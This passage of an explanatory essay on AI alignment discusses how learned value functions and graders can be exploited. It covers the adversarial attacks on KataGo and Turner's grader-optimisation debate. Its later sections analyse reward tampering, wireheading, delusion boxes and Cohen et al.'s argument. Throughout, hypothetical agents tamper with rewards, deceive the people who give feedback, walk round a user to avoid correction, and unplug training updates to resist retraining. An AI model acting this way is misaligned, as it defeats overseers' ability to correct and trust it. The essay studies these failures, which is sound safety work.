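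The second safeguard works only after a bad plan has been carried out, and it fails if the proposer offers good plans until it has the chance to do something irreversible. The first safeguard is more convincing for an agent with a separate, purpose-built world model than for one in which a single large network learns to predict, propose plans and choose actions together.

V̂ can also err without a hostile proposer. A simple value function may be unable to judge an abstract plan, such as a ten-year research programme. Suppose the world model forecasts how well each plan will serve the agent's goals, and these forecasts have been reliable. V̂ may then learn to give high ratings to plans with favourable forecasts. The world model's beliefs about the agent's goals would then determine what the agent does, and if those beliefs are slightly wrong, V̂ will rate the wrong plans highly. Rewards can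 correct this while learning continues, but only for plans whose results arrive soon enough to learn from.

The Go experiments are the closest test of how easily something with different aims can exploit a value function. The adversary needed far less training than KataGo, and the only access it needed was the ability to run KataGo's network. Its success shows that a value function can be easy to mislead. But the adversary was an outside opponent, so its success doesn't show that training will produce a component that tries to mislead the value function.

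### Which errors continued learning repairs

KataGo's developers tried to repair the blind spot with more training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

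Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued and expanded training on attack positions. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

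| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Different ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Trick involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
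| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The attack in the first row wins only 27% of games when KataGo uses 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. The long ring attack almost entirely stopped working with eight times as much search. But every defended program remained vulnerable to some new attack, usually another kind of ring.

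After nine rounds of continued training, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. It remained vulnerable to new variations of the attack, although people find the variations about equally easy to defend against. The transformer also failed, so the convolutional design was not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does.

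Finding errors also took much more computing power than fixing them. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries used 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that more efficient ways of finding attacks, or training against a more varied population of opponents, might eventually close the gap.

A planner that learns alone has no adversary to expose its errors. Like the cleaning robot, it corrects its value estimates only for what it tries. Lookahead can steer it away from what it overestimates, leaving those errors uncorrected, as in Lin and colleagues' six-situation world.

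Go also differs from most tasks in that the final score is correct however badly KataGo misjudges a position, so every lost game provides accurate information about the mistake. An agent trained with a reward model doesn't always get accurate information, because the reward model can share V̂'s mistake, as it came to with the photo over the camera. When that happens, further training reinforces the mistake.

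## Wanting a high evaluation versus wanting the outcome

An error in an evaluation does more damage if the agent is looking for it. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that whether an agent looks for such errors depends on what it wants. Suppose two agents use the same imperfect estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. One wants diamonds, and the other wants its plans to get a high estimate. If a plan raises the estimate without producing diamonds, only the second agent benefits. Turner calls that agent a grader-optimiser, because its main or only aim is a high output from a function that evaluates its plans. He thinks developers should stop trying to build such agents.

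### The argument against grader-optimisation

Turner starts from a design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Developers who want diamonds might build a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield, then train the actor to propose the plans that score highest. He argues that this fails even if training gives the actor exactly the aim the developers intended. The argument has four premises:

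1. The actor aims at the highest score it can get, and it can choose from a very large range of plans.
2. Any grader that people can build will score some of those plans far too high.
3. A capable actor will find such plans.
4. An agent that wants diamonds has no reason to look for them.

If all four are true, the plans of a more capable actor will score higher and have less to do with diamonds.

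An agent with ten options at each of 20 steps can choose from 10²⁰ plans. Turner accepts that an agent with only a few possible actions would cause little trouble of this kind, but he expects some actions to exploit the grader if an action can be three paragraphs of English.

Turner gives examples of graders that look hard to fool. In one, enhanced humans spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan before writing down how many diamonds it would produce. He expects that some long sequence of commands would damage their judgement and make them write down a huge number. Another grader counts the diamonds in a simulation of the world 100 years from now. A plan could score well by making diamonds that exist only briefly around that date, or by exploiting a mistake in the simulation. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence,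 and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These figures are his judgement, not experimental results.

He expects the same failure even with simple goals, such as moving a single strawberry or playing noughts and crosses, as long as the actor can choose among real-world plans. That condition matters because a program that can only place noughts on a grid can't exploit the rules, which score every finished game correctly. A robot that plays against a person, however, could also win by persuading the scorekeeper that it had three in a row.

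A reader pointed out that some graders cannot be fooled, such as one that gives 1 to a single exact plan (sitting on a certain chair and chewing gum in a certain way) and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed and narrowed his claim to the following. Nobody knows how to design an agent that searches all real-world plans and picks one that people could not have specified themselves but that does what they wanted. The narrower claim still covers most of what people would want a very capable AI to do.

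Developers often hope that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, so that a grader could supervise a more capable actor. Turner argues that this advantage disappears when the actor understands the grader and designs plans to defeat it. The adversary that beat KataGo supports his argument, since it was a far weaker player than KataGo and needed much less training.

Turner also appeals to the non-adversarial principle that designers should not build a computation directed against them. Such a computation wastes computing power even if it never succeeds. In a grader-optimiser, the actor uses computing power to search for the grader's weaknesses, while the grader uses it to resist.

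### The two children

Turner illustrates the last premise with a thought experiment in which a mother whose son is misbehaving at school can choose what he cares about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well (Turner's "value-child"), or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour (his "evaluation-child").

Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother. He uses it to rate each plan and picks the plan with the highest rating, much as a reward-model optimiser does. At first he studies as hard as value-child. But as he learns more about his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, his model of her starts to give slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. He spends more time there and less on his work.

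When he becomes far more intelligent than his mother, he discovers that his model of her has a much larger flaw. If he writes a certain string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Doing this is now his best plan, and it involves no schoolwork. Even if value-child became just as intelligent, he would have no use for the symbols, because writing them would not count as working hard.

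Value-child still makes plans and rates them. In Turner's more detailed version, his friends are talking about a computer game before school. He predicts that he will daydream about the game in his maths class and learn less, traces the problem to the conversation, and looks for a way out of it. He asks one friend about a homework question and walks off. His ratings help him choose what to do, but he isn't trying to find the plan with the highest possible rating.

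Turner's claim is about a trained agent's motives, so it does not rule out grading during training. For example, developers might give a robot a reward of 1 whenever it touches a diamond. The reward changes the robot without necessarily making it want reward. The claim also doesn't depend on the agent physically tampering with anything. Suppose a plan's grade is how highly Albert Einstein would rate it after thinking about it for a while. The agent can't bribe or threaten Einstein, because he is dead, but it could still search for plans that would have fooled him.

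A person can compare plans without being a grader-optimiser. If a man thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is just choosing by gut feeling. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

### When the values are wrong as well

In the story, value-child has exactly the values his mother wanted. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this makes the comparison unfair. He argued that any useful AI will select strongly among possible actions, and that information about what is good has to come from people. If that information is slightly wrong when it reaches the AI, strong selection will produce bad outcomes whether the error is in a grader or in the AI's values. Shah asks why the mother would not end up with "almost-value-child", who values challenges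 that require hard work and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

Another commenter defended Turner by comparing how much developers have to get right. To get diamonds from a grader-optimiser, they have to give it the intended aim and also build a grader that it can't exploit, whereas an agent that wants diamonds only needs the intended aim. Suppose developers have a 50% chance of giving either agent its intended aim and, independently, a 10% chance of building a secure grader. The grader-optimiser then has a 5% chance of succeeding in making diamonds, compared with 50% for the other agent.

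Shah replied that both tasks depend on judging the AI's plans accurately. If an AI in training holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and developers reward it because they think the diamonds are real, it may learn to want pictures of diamonds. Developers who could reliably avoid such mistakes would already have a good grader. If they have a 10% chance of gaining this ability, and only then a 50% chance of instilling whichever aim they choose, each approach has a 5% chance of working.

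Shah called this argument loose. He accepted that judging plans fairly well might be enough to instil good values, while a grader-optimiser might need a nearly perfect grader. The experiments on trained policies partly support this difference. In Lyu and colleagues' control runs, exploits that the policy rarely produced did not take hold, whereas a search for the highest score can choose an exploit after finding it once. But training does not tolerate much error either, as Khalifa and colleagues found when their fine-tuning data contained a few cheats.

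The two approaches also differ after training. The developers of an agent that wants diamonds have to judge only what it does in training, whereas a grader has to judge every plan that a grader-optimiser ever considers, including those it considers after becoming much more capable. Shah answered that growing more capable is risky for both, just as many people would probably destroy themselves by accident if they could edit their own brains. He added that a good grader would reject plans that make the actor more intelligent without strengthening the grader too. Turner's defender pointed out that this works only if some safe plan scores higher than every plan that fools the grader. That is a strong condition, and it assumes much of the security that Turner doubts.

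One clear advantage of a grader-optimiser is that its evaluations can change. If the evaluator is uncertain whether people would prefer diamonds or sapphires, it can give the highest score to a plan that helps them decide, whereas an agent trained to want diamonds will make diamonds. Shah and Turner's defender agreed by the end that neither approach is obviously better, but still found direct values more promising.

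### Which graders the argument covers

Steven Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to a particular kind of grader, one that is simple, never changes, ignores how suspicious a plan looks, and has to score an enormous range of unusual plans. A grader could instead store a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and average the grades of those that match a plan. Such a grader would work about as well with a few patterns missing, so Byrnes saw no reason to think that only an agent without a grader can tolerate imperfections.

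However, a grader can tolerate missing patterns and still be easy to exploit. Removing a few patterns at random shows how well the grader handles ordinary plans, but an actor looks for the plans it handles worst, as the adversary did with KataGo. Changing the grader over time is a better defence, because it can remove exploits people have noticed.

Byrnes also argued that the conflict between designer and agent remains when the agent has values of its own. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an AI that wants diamonds, but the AI's idea of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. If the AI finds an ingenious way to make many of what it considers diamonds, the programmer will see this as an exploit, even though the AI has made no mistake by its own standards.

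After talking with Byrnes, Turner blamed much of their disagreement on his own writing. In December 2022 he added a note that "grader-optimisation" applies only when the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor is optimising, not whenever optimisation includes a grader.

Byrnes distinguishes hedonists from other motivated agents. Any motivated agent does what its evaluation favours, in the sense that people do what feels to them like a good idea, which is close to a tautology. A hedonist also thinks about how to have that feeling as strongly as possible. In Byrnes's terms, an agent's goals are somewhere on its map of the world. They may be on the part that shows diamonds, or the part that shows the agent's own evaluation producing a high number. Both agents use an evaluation to choose, but only the hedonist has a high evaluation as a goal. Turner replied that he found nothing in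 this to disagree with.

### An agent that guards against its own mistakes

Shah's next example was an AI that wants diamonds and runs huge fleets of diamond factories. It thinks of a process that saves energy but adds impurities. At that scale, even a 0.001% improvement is valuable, so the AI studies its concept of a diamond to work out how much impurity is acceptable. In looking for better ways to make diamonds, it starts to probe its own concept for weak points, much as an actor probes a grader.

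Turner's defender answered that this AI wants to avoid fooling itself. The AI might notice that 99.9% purity is acceptable but that repeated small concessions would eventually leave it making something else, so it might commit to a fixed threshold before changing the process. It would need some such precaution, because if it compared each product only with the previous one, and each change kept 99.9% of the remaining purity, 100 changes would reduce purity to about 90%.

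Shah thinks a grader-optimiser that can reflect on itself would take precautions to protect its goal, as the factory AI does. Turner describes a man called Bill who wants only to believe that he owns real diamonds and doesn't care whether he does. Shah suggests that Bill might study neuroscience and consciousness before putting electrodes in his brain, in case the person who ends up with the belief is no longer Bill.

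This weakens the appeal to the non-adversarial principle. A grader-optimiser that never questions its grader is in conflict with the people who wanted diamonds, but not with itself. Turner's defender conceded that he had claimed too much on this point. An agent whose values differ from its designers' is also in conflict with them.

Turner accepts that value-child can be fooled. A reader known as tailcalled imagined the boy learning from a popular book that brain surgery can cure various conditions. The boy then asks a friend to operate on him so that he will work harder, and dies. Turner agreed that the boy had overestimated a plan, but argued that value-child does not seek out such mistakes, though he can make them by accident or because someone deceives him. One of an agent's values can also bias how the agent judges a plan by another value. A person who wants a golden laptop may dwell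 on how buying it would help the economy, because that makes the purchase appeal to his wish to help others. Turner expects this problem to disappear once an agent is intelligent enough to settle conflicts between its values.

In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), Turner adds that an agent can choose what to think about. Suppose one possible plan is to simulate a hostile superintelligence in detail, and the simulated being would persuade the agent to give the plan an enormous rating. A grader-optimiser would want that rating. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that thinking this plan through would not produce any, so it thinks about better manufacturing methods instead.

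Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, described a similar agent that treats its evaluation as an approximation to an ideal standard. If the agent considers the plan "search as widely as possible and do whatever I rate highest", it can infer that the search would turn up plans it rates highly by mistake, so it gives that plan a low rating. Turner likes the result but doubts that people have an ideal standard in addition to their ordinary values. He thinks their ordinary values already steer them away from such plans.

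Turner also imagines Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objecting that a more intelligent agent would consider more options, which would bring back the optimiser's curse. Turner answers that an agent that wants diamonds would not want to become more intelligent in a way that made it fool itself, because it would then end up with fewer diamonds.

All of this requires the agent to recognise a dangerous line of thought before following it. An agent could plausibly do this with a plan to simulate a hostile superintelligence, because the description alone is enough to warn it. This is much harder when the dangerous plan looks ordinary, as KataGo's moves did while it was building its rings.

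### Where the value-guided planner falls

Turner sketched his own planner in pseudocode. It starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five possible changes, and predicts the consequences of each. It keeps any change that a function called the "diamond shard" rates as an improvement, then samples more. When it can't improve the plan further, it acts. This is close to a value-guided planner, with the diamond shard as its value function.

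Shah was surprised that Turner did not count this as a grader-optimiser, because the loop's only purpose seems to be raising the diamond shard's rating. Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory definition that separated the two. He compared the loop to gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps without sampling from all the best possible networks. He also argued that the source of the proposals matters. An agent that learned to plan by making diamonds will propose ways to make diamonds, while one that learned to plan by getting high outputs from a diamond grader may propose studying the grader's code.

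Shah accepted that the proposals would differ. But the difference then comes from how developers trained the two agents, which Turner had left out of the comparison.

By Turner's definition, a value-guided planner is not a grader-optimiser, because it uses V̂ to rank outcomes and need not value a high output from V̂ itself. However, an exhaustive search removes most of the practical difference. If a grader-optimiser and a value-guided planner apply the same function to every possible plan and choose the highest-rated one, they will choose the same plan. Turner agrees that this is dangerous and objects to searching all plans for the highest value of any fixed function, even if the agent does not value evaluations for their own sake.

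With a narrower search, the chance of finding a plan that V̂ greatly overrates depends on how many plans the planner compares and where they come from. Suppose V̂ greatly overrates one in a million of the plans that an ordinary planner proposes. The chance of finding at least one of these is five in a million if the planner compares five plans, 63% if it compares a million, and almost 100% if it compares ten million. If a planner has instead learned to propose plans that exploit V̂, and V̂ overrates one in 100 of them, 500 proposals are enough for a 99% chance. As Shah noted, considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because something still has to select those few.

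This fits the finding by He et al. that MuZero plans better when its search stays near familiar actions. For the same reason, Turner's argument applies less strongly to best-of-16 sampling, unless the language model has already learned to write answers that exploit the reward model.

### Can imperfect values be good enough?

Turner also claims that an agent's values don't have to be right everywhere. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, he describes a value as a collection of learned influences on decisions, which he calls shards. Each shard acts only in certain situations. A person who values candy may have thousands of shards, including one that makes him reach for candy when he sees it, one that makes him plan to get some when he is hungry, and one that makes his mouth water at the word. He would still value candy if he lost the shard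 that makes his mouth water.

Values can also differ without much harm. One student cares slightly more about grades and studies exam technique, while another cares slightly more about learning and forgets a quiz because she is reading about physics. Both will probably do well at school. Some bad influences on behaviour may almost never take effect. Turner describes a kind man who becomes abusive only in a particular holiday home, which he can avoid if he knows this.

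A set of habits about candy does not necessarily rank all possible futures, so on this account there may be nothing to maximise. Turner therefore calls the idea of maximising it a type error. This defence fits a trained policy with many separate habits better than a value-guided planner, because V̂ assigns a number to every outcome the planner considers and the planner picks the outcome with the highest number.

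A value-guided planner can still do well if the errors in its value estimate, V̂, are small. If V̂ is wrong by at most ε about every plan the planner considers, the plan it chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best of them. In the worst case, V̂ is ε too low for the best plan and ε too high for another, so a plan that is 2ε worse can tie with the best. If the best plan is worth 10 and ε is 1, the chosen plan is worth at least 8.

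The same limit holds for a grader-optimiser whose grader is this accurate. Shah similarly said that a grader can have flaws and still be reliable enough that the agent can't exploit them. But the limit covers only the plans the planner considers. If V̂ overrates even one of them by 50, ε is at least 50 and the limit is useless. V̂ therefore has to be roughly right about every plan the search reaches, though not about the rest. This makes Turner's argument about motives most useful as a reason to expect an agent that wants the outcome to reach fewer badly overrated plans.

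The kind of error matters as well as its size. Shah pointed out that losing one influence out of thousands is a mild error compared with learning the wrong target. For example, if developers reward an AI for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may make diamonds in training and later fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner accepts that a superintelligent AI that mainly wanted something irrelevant, such as paperclips, would be deadly. So his claim covers gaps and small differences in a value aimed at roughly the right thing.

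A reader worried that making the candy value slightly stronger could suddenly make an agent prefer to kill everyone and take their candy. Turner agreed that such abrupt changes will occur and called them a key source of danger. He said that many other changes would be harmless, but that he did not yet know how to tell them from the dangerous ones.

Another reader doubted that a capable agent would keep acting from separate habits. Suppose value-child has to study alone on a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. The habits that kept him working at school no longer apply. To keep working, he has to recognise that hard work is one of his values, make it an explicit goal and plan for it. This lets him cope with a new situation straight away, but it also gives him something to maximise. The reader fears that a kind person could likewise combine habits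 such as not killing and cheering people up into a single theory of the good, then follow it to extremes that the original habits would have ruled out.

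## Changing the source of the reward

In the examples so far, only the developers could change the reward model, but a capable agent might be able to change it too. Suppose the cleaning robot learns the password to the computer that runs its reward model. It could then edit the model so that every camera image scores 100.

An agent that predicts the reward it will receive expects 100 per episode after the edit, so it makes the edit. An agent that scores the same future with today's reward model prefers to clean the room, because cleaning scores 5, while the edit would leave the room dirty, which today's model might score 0. Both agents are reward-model optimisers, and they choose the same plans as long as nothing can change the reward model.

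### Using a function and mentioning it

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement learning is a poor basis for extremely intelligent machines, because such a machine would aim at high reward and people want other things. His alternative, the observation-utility agent, judges possible futures with its present utility function U. If h is a possible history of actions and observations, each agent chooses the action that maximises one of these sums:

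- reinforcement learner: Σₕ P(h | action) × (total reward in h)
- observation-utility agent: Σₕ P(h | action) × U(h)

The rewards in h are the numbers the agent expects to receive from whatever is sending them by then. The agent scores possible futures with the function U it has when it decides, so it uses the old U even to score a future in which it replaces U.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is in France" uses the word, while "'Paris' has five letters" only mentions it. An observation-utility agent uses its utility function, whereas an agent that maximises "the output of the utility module" only mentions it, and can succeed by replacing the function in the module with one that gives higher scores. Designers of the second kind of agent could punish each form of tampering they think of, or try to convince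 it that tampering is impossible, but Demski thinks they would be struggling against its incentives until they changed the design.

An early critic thought the distinction was an illusion. Any machine that maximises U needs hardware to calculate U, so we could describe it as two machines, one of which picks actions to maximise the other's output. Dewey replied that the agent tries to bring about futures that score highly by its present function, rather than futures in which it will assign high utility, and altering the hardware seldom helps it do so. The critic showed that the agent may be able to alter its function, but not that it would have a reason to.

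### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper they first released in 2019, worked through the idea in a small grid world. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

R = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

Each θ is either 1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so θ_d should be 1 and θ_r should be −1, but at the start these values are swapped. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both. The grid also has a square for each θ, and the agent can reverse that θ's sign by standing there.

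Write S_t for the situation at step t and Θ_t for the two settings at that step. At step k, the agents maximise these sums over all later steps t:

- standard agent: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)
- agent that optimises its current reward function: Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

Only the subscript on Θ differs. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The standard agent sets both θs to 1, pushes all three objects in and receives a reward of 3 per step. The user would value this outcome at 1 − 2 = −1. The other agent gains nothing by setting θ_d to 1, because its current reward function would still subtract a point for the diamond.

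Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with perhaps the first version of this design, from 2007, for agents that can rewrite their own source code. A complication of the design is time inconsistency. The agent's objective changes whenever its reward function does, so it might push the rocks in, pass the user and then push them out again. Its behaviour before the change depends on whether it takes the change into account.

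A TI-considering (time-inconsistency-considering) agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. If it passes the user, it will later collect the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1. If it walks round the user, it will collect the rocks, for a score of 2, so it avoids the user.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions will follow its current reward function. It expects to collect the rocks whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to take a longer route to avoid the user. It passes the user, who corrects the reward function, and then it collects the diamond.

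| Agent | What it ends up collecting | Reward it receives per step | Worth to the user per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everything, after setting both θs to 1 | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | The two rocks, after avoiding the user | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | The diamond, after passing the user | 1 | 1 |

### The price of protecting a function

The TI-considering agent never tampers to get easy reward, but it resists correction. With these numbers it does even worse for the user than the agent that tampers. It could know that the user prefers diamonds and still walk round to avoid correction, because its current reward function rewards rocks.

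The same behaviour is useful when the reward function is right, because a TI-considering agent would protect it from accidents and vandals, whereas a TI-ignoring agent would let anyone change it. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the function or to let the user change it. Developers who expect to find mistakes in their reward model have a strong reason to prefer the TI-ignoring agent.

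However, that agent is indifferent to correction and does nothing to help it. It met the user only because the user was on its way. It would have had no reason to go to a user in a far corner, or to leave the equipment for sending corrections intact if that equipment had blocked its path. It can also waste effort, for example by starting a year-long project the day before the developers change its function.

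Developers might get a TI-ignoring or TI-considering agent without choosing which. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to produce TI-ignoring agents. Q-learning calculates its target as if the agent will take the highest-rated action next, even if something will make it act differently. Some versions of SARSA, a similar algorithm that uses the action the agent actually takes next, may produce TI-considering agents instead.

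The results for both variants come from causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it can affect. An agent can have an incentive to change something only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to the agent's objective. Such a chain does not prove that the incentive exists.

The diagrams also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. This would be false if, for instance, other agents could read the function, and an agent might then adopt a more cooperative one to win their trust.

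### Learning a function without steering it

An agent could avoid resisting correction by treating its function as something it has yet to learn. Dewey's value learner does this. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* describes it as an agent with a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating that distribution from its history. It chooses the action that maximises

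Σₕ P(h | action) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

The probabilities P(U | h) are those the agent would have after history h, so they depend on what it counts as evidence. Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to the user wanting diamonds or rocks, and it can collect one diamond or ten rocks. If it asks an open question and trusts the answer, the expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. If it asks a leading question that always gets the answer "rocks", and its rules treat that answer as proof, the expected value is 10, so it will ask the leading question.

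Better rules would give the answer to a leading question no weight. The agent would still assign 50% to each possibility after hearing the answer, so collecting rocks would be worth only 5, and it would ask the open question. But the designers have to supply these rules. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from data how the user's messages relate to that reward.

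They also describe an agent that avoids this difficulty by optimising the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects the diamond. Its actions can't change what would have happened under the harmless policy.

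Both kinds of learner still have a reason to gather information, and Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might do so by forcefully interrogating the user. Either learner could also ignore a real correction, because it wrongly judges the correction uninformative or because the user would not have made that correction under the harmless policy. Designers could make the agent TI-ignoring about its learning process as well, so that it would have no reason to stop the user from replacing the whole process.

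### Tampering with inputs and with people

An agent can leave its reward function alone and change the information the function receives. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proposed an extreme case in 2011, the delusion box, which lets an agent control its own observations. Hibbard (2013) recounts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that they showed reinforcement learning agents will choose to use it.

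Evaluating possible futures with the current reward model does not prevent this if the model scores observations. A cleaning robot that uses its current reward model would still tape the photo over its camera, because that model scores only the camera image.

Hibbard's solution is a utility function that scores the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. A robot that has covered its own camera can still work out that the room is dirty. Hibbard gives himself as an example. He predicts from his model of the world that taking methamphetamine would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values both now, so he doesn't take it. A TI-considering agent reasons the same way, and an agent with bad values could use this reasoning to refuse correction.

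This solution needs an accurate model of the world. Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler problems than delusion, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

Everitt and colleagues add that the utility function also has to interpret the world model correctly. One version of a model might represent 90% confidence that the room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function fitted to the old version would then assign higher utility to dirty rooms. A TI-considering agent could therefore have a reason to prevent its world model from being retrained, even if retraining would make the model more accurate.

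A function could also score the whole history, including the agent's actions, as Dewey's does, and so penalise taping up a photo. In a version of the grid world where the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, a suitable function would reward the agent only for taking one step up and one step right, and then stopping. But designers who knew the right actions in advance could program them directly.

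People who give feedback are another target, and here it matters what their feedback is for. If it only trains the reward function, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it. A TI-considering agent does have a reason, because it can protect its function by persuading people that no correction is necessary. If the present function measures people's approval, even a TI-ignoring agent has a reason to deceive them or make them easier to please. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. (Wireheading means obtaining reward directly from its source, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.)

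| What the agent could change | Does judging by the present function remove the reason to change it? |
|---|---|
| The reward function's code | Yes, but a TI-considering agent gains a reason to protect it |
| The function's inputs | Only if the function scores an accurate world model or recognises tampering in the history |
| Feedback that will train the function | Yes for a TI-ignoring agent, no for a TI-considering one |
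| People whose approval the function measures | No |

Some flaws involve no tampering. If the table-cleaning robot throws a sheet over the mess, its camera still shows the table accurately and its reward model is unchanged. The current model wrongly gives covered messes a high score, and using it to judge future outcomes preserves that mistake.

### The message and what it refers to

Developers could try to avoid all this by sending rewards when they are satisfied and letting the agent work out what satisfied them. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent could always conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied the developers. They analysed an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations, and found that no observation can refute this conclusion.

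Suppose a robot is 90% confident that its goal is a clean room and 10% confident that its goal is a high number on the reward channel. It has always received 5 for cleaning, as both hypotheses predict, so more cleaning will not change these probabilities. Now it finds a way to make the channel read 100. Tampering is worth 100 if the number is the goal and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 10, compared with 5 for cleaning. The robot has a reason to tamper even though it thinks the number is probably not its goal.

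Labelled examples can leave the same ambiguity. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) describes a hypothetical system that learns a model of the world and a classifier that recognises successful bridge-building in that model. The developers want the classifier to learn "a bridge has been built", but "this is one of the situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system" fits the examples at least as well. More negative examples don't help, because people label those too. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody labels anything, though those people would first need to understand the system's model of the world.

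Cohen and colleagues' argument applies to agents that treat reward as evidence about their goal. An observation-utility agent with a fixed U has nothing to infer about its goal. A value-guided planner need not infer its goal from reward either, since training can change its value function without the planner forming a hypothesis about what the reward meant.

### When the agent's values keep changing

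A value-guided planner evaluates possible futures with its current value function, V̂, so it resembles an observation-utility agent. If V̂ rates clean rooms highly and altered reward models poorly, the planner has no reason to alter its reward model. But V̂ is still being learned, and every reward can change it.

Byrnes pictures learning as an outside process that edits the agent's desires. He expects the agent to sabotage that process by default as soon as it can, because an agent is more likely to achieve what it wants now if it keeps wanting it.

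Suppose, for example, that the warehouse robot rates a day of delivering parcels at 10 and a day of stacking pallets at 1, and the developers begin training it to stack pallets. If the robot lets the training continue, it will spend its days on work it now rates at 1. It has a reason to unplug the cable that carries the updates, because it would then go on delivering parcels.

To reach this conclusion, the robot has to know about the training, predict how the training will change its later choices, and look far enough ahead for the difference to matter. Otherwise it behaves like a TI-ignoring agent. MuZero, for example, uses its current networks to choose and rate every move it simulates, and its model of a game does not include its own training, so it cannot plan to obstruct that training.

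An agent that can predict the changes may not mind all of them. Byrnes would not care if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would care very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. Similarly, the warehouse robot would have little reason to resist training that only changed the order in which it loaded parcels.

Byrnes's preferred solution is an agent that wants the editing process to continue. Very precise rewards might produce this desire. If developers had tools for finding concepts inside the world model, they could instead find the concept of the process continuing undisturbed and set its desirability very high by hand. He thinks that keeping the agent ignorant of the process or protecting the process with computer security is less promising.

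He also wants supervisors to be able to change an agent's motivations as quickly as a driver turns a steering wheel. In his design where a simpler function rates learned predictions, they could change that function directly. This would avoid a long retraining period that the agent could interrupt, although the agent might still object if it expected the change.

### Approval of single actions

Demski's third kind of agent, after reward predictors and observation-utility agents, is the approval-directed agent. It takes the action a person would most approve of now, without planning to raise that person's later approval. Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2014.

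The post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) explains how this repeats Dewey's approach with a person in place of the function. An agent that wants a person's future approval could brainwash them to get it. If the person as they are now judges the plan instead, a plan to brainwash them gets a low score.

However, no person could judge every plan. Byrnes notes that a human considers several plans per second, or millions per year, and an AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations. The AI would have to use a learned imitation of the person, which could be wrong about unusual plans, as reward models are. The imitation would also limit the AI to what the person understands. An AI working on advanced nanotechnology might consider a plan in terms its supervisor had never heard of, and the imitation of the supervisor would have no basis for judging it.

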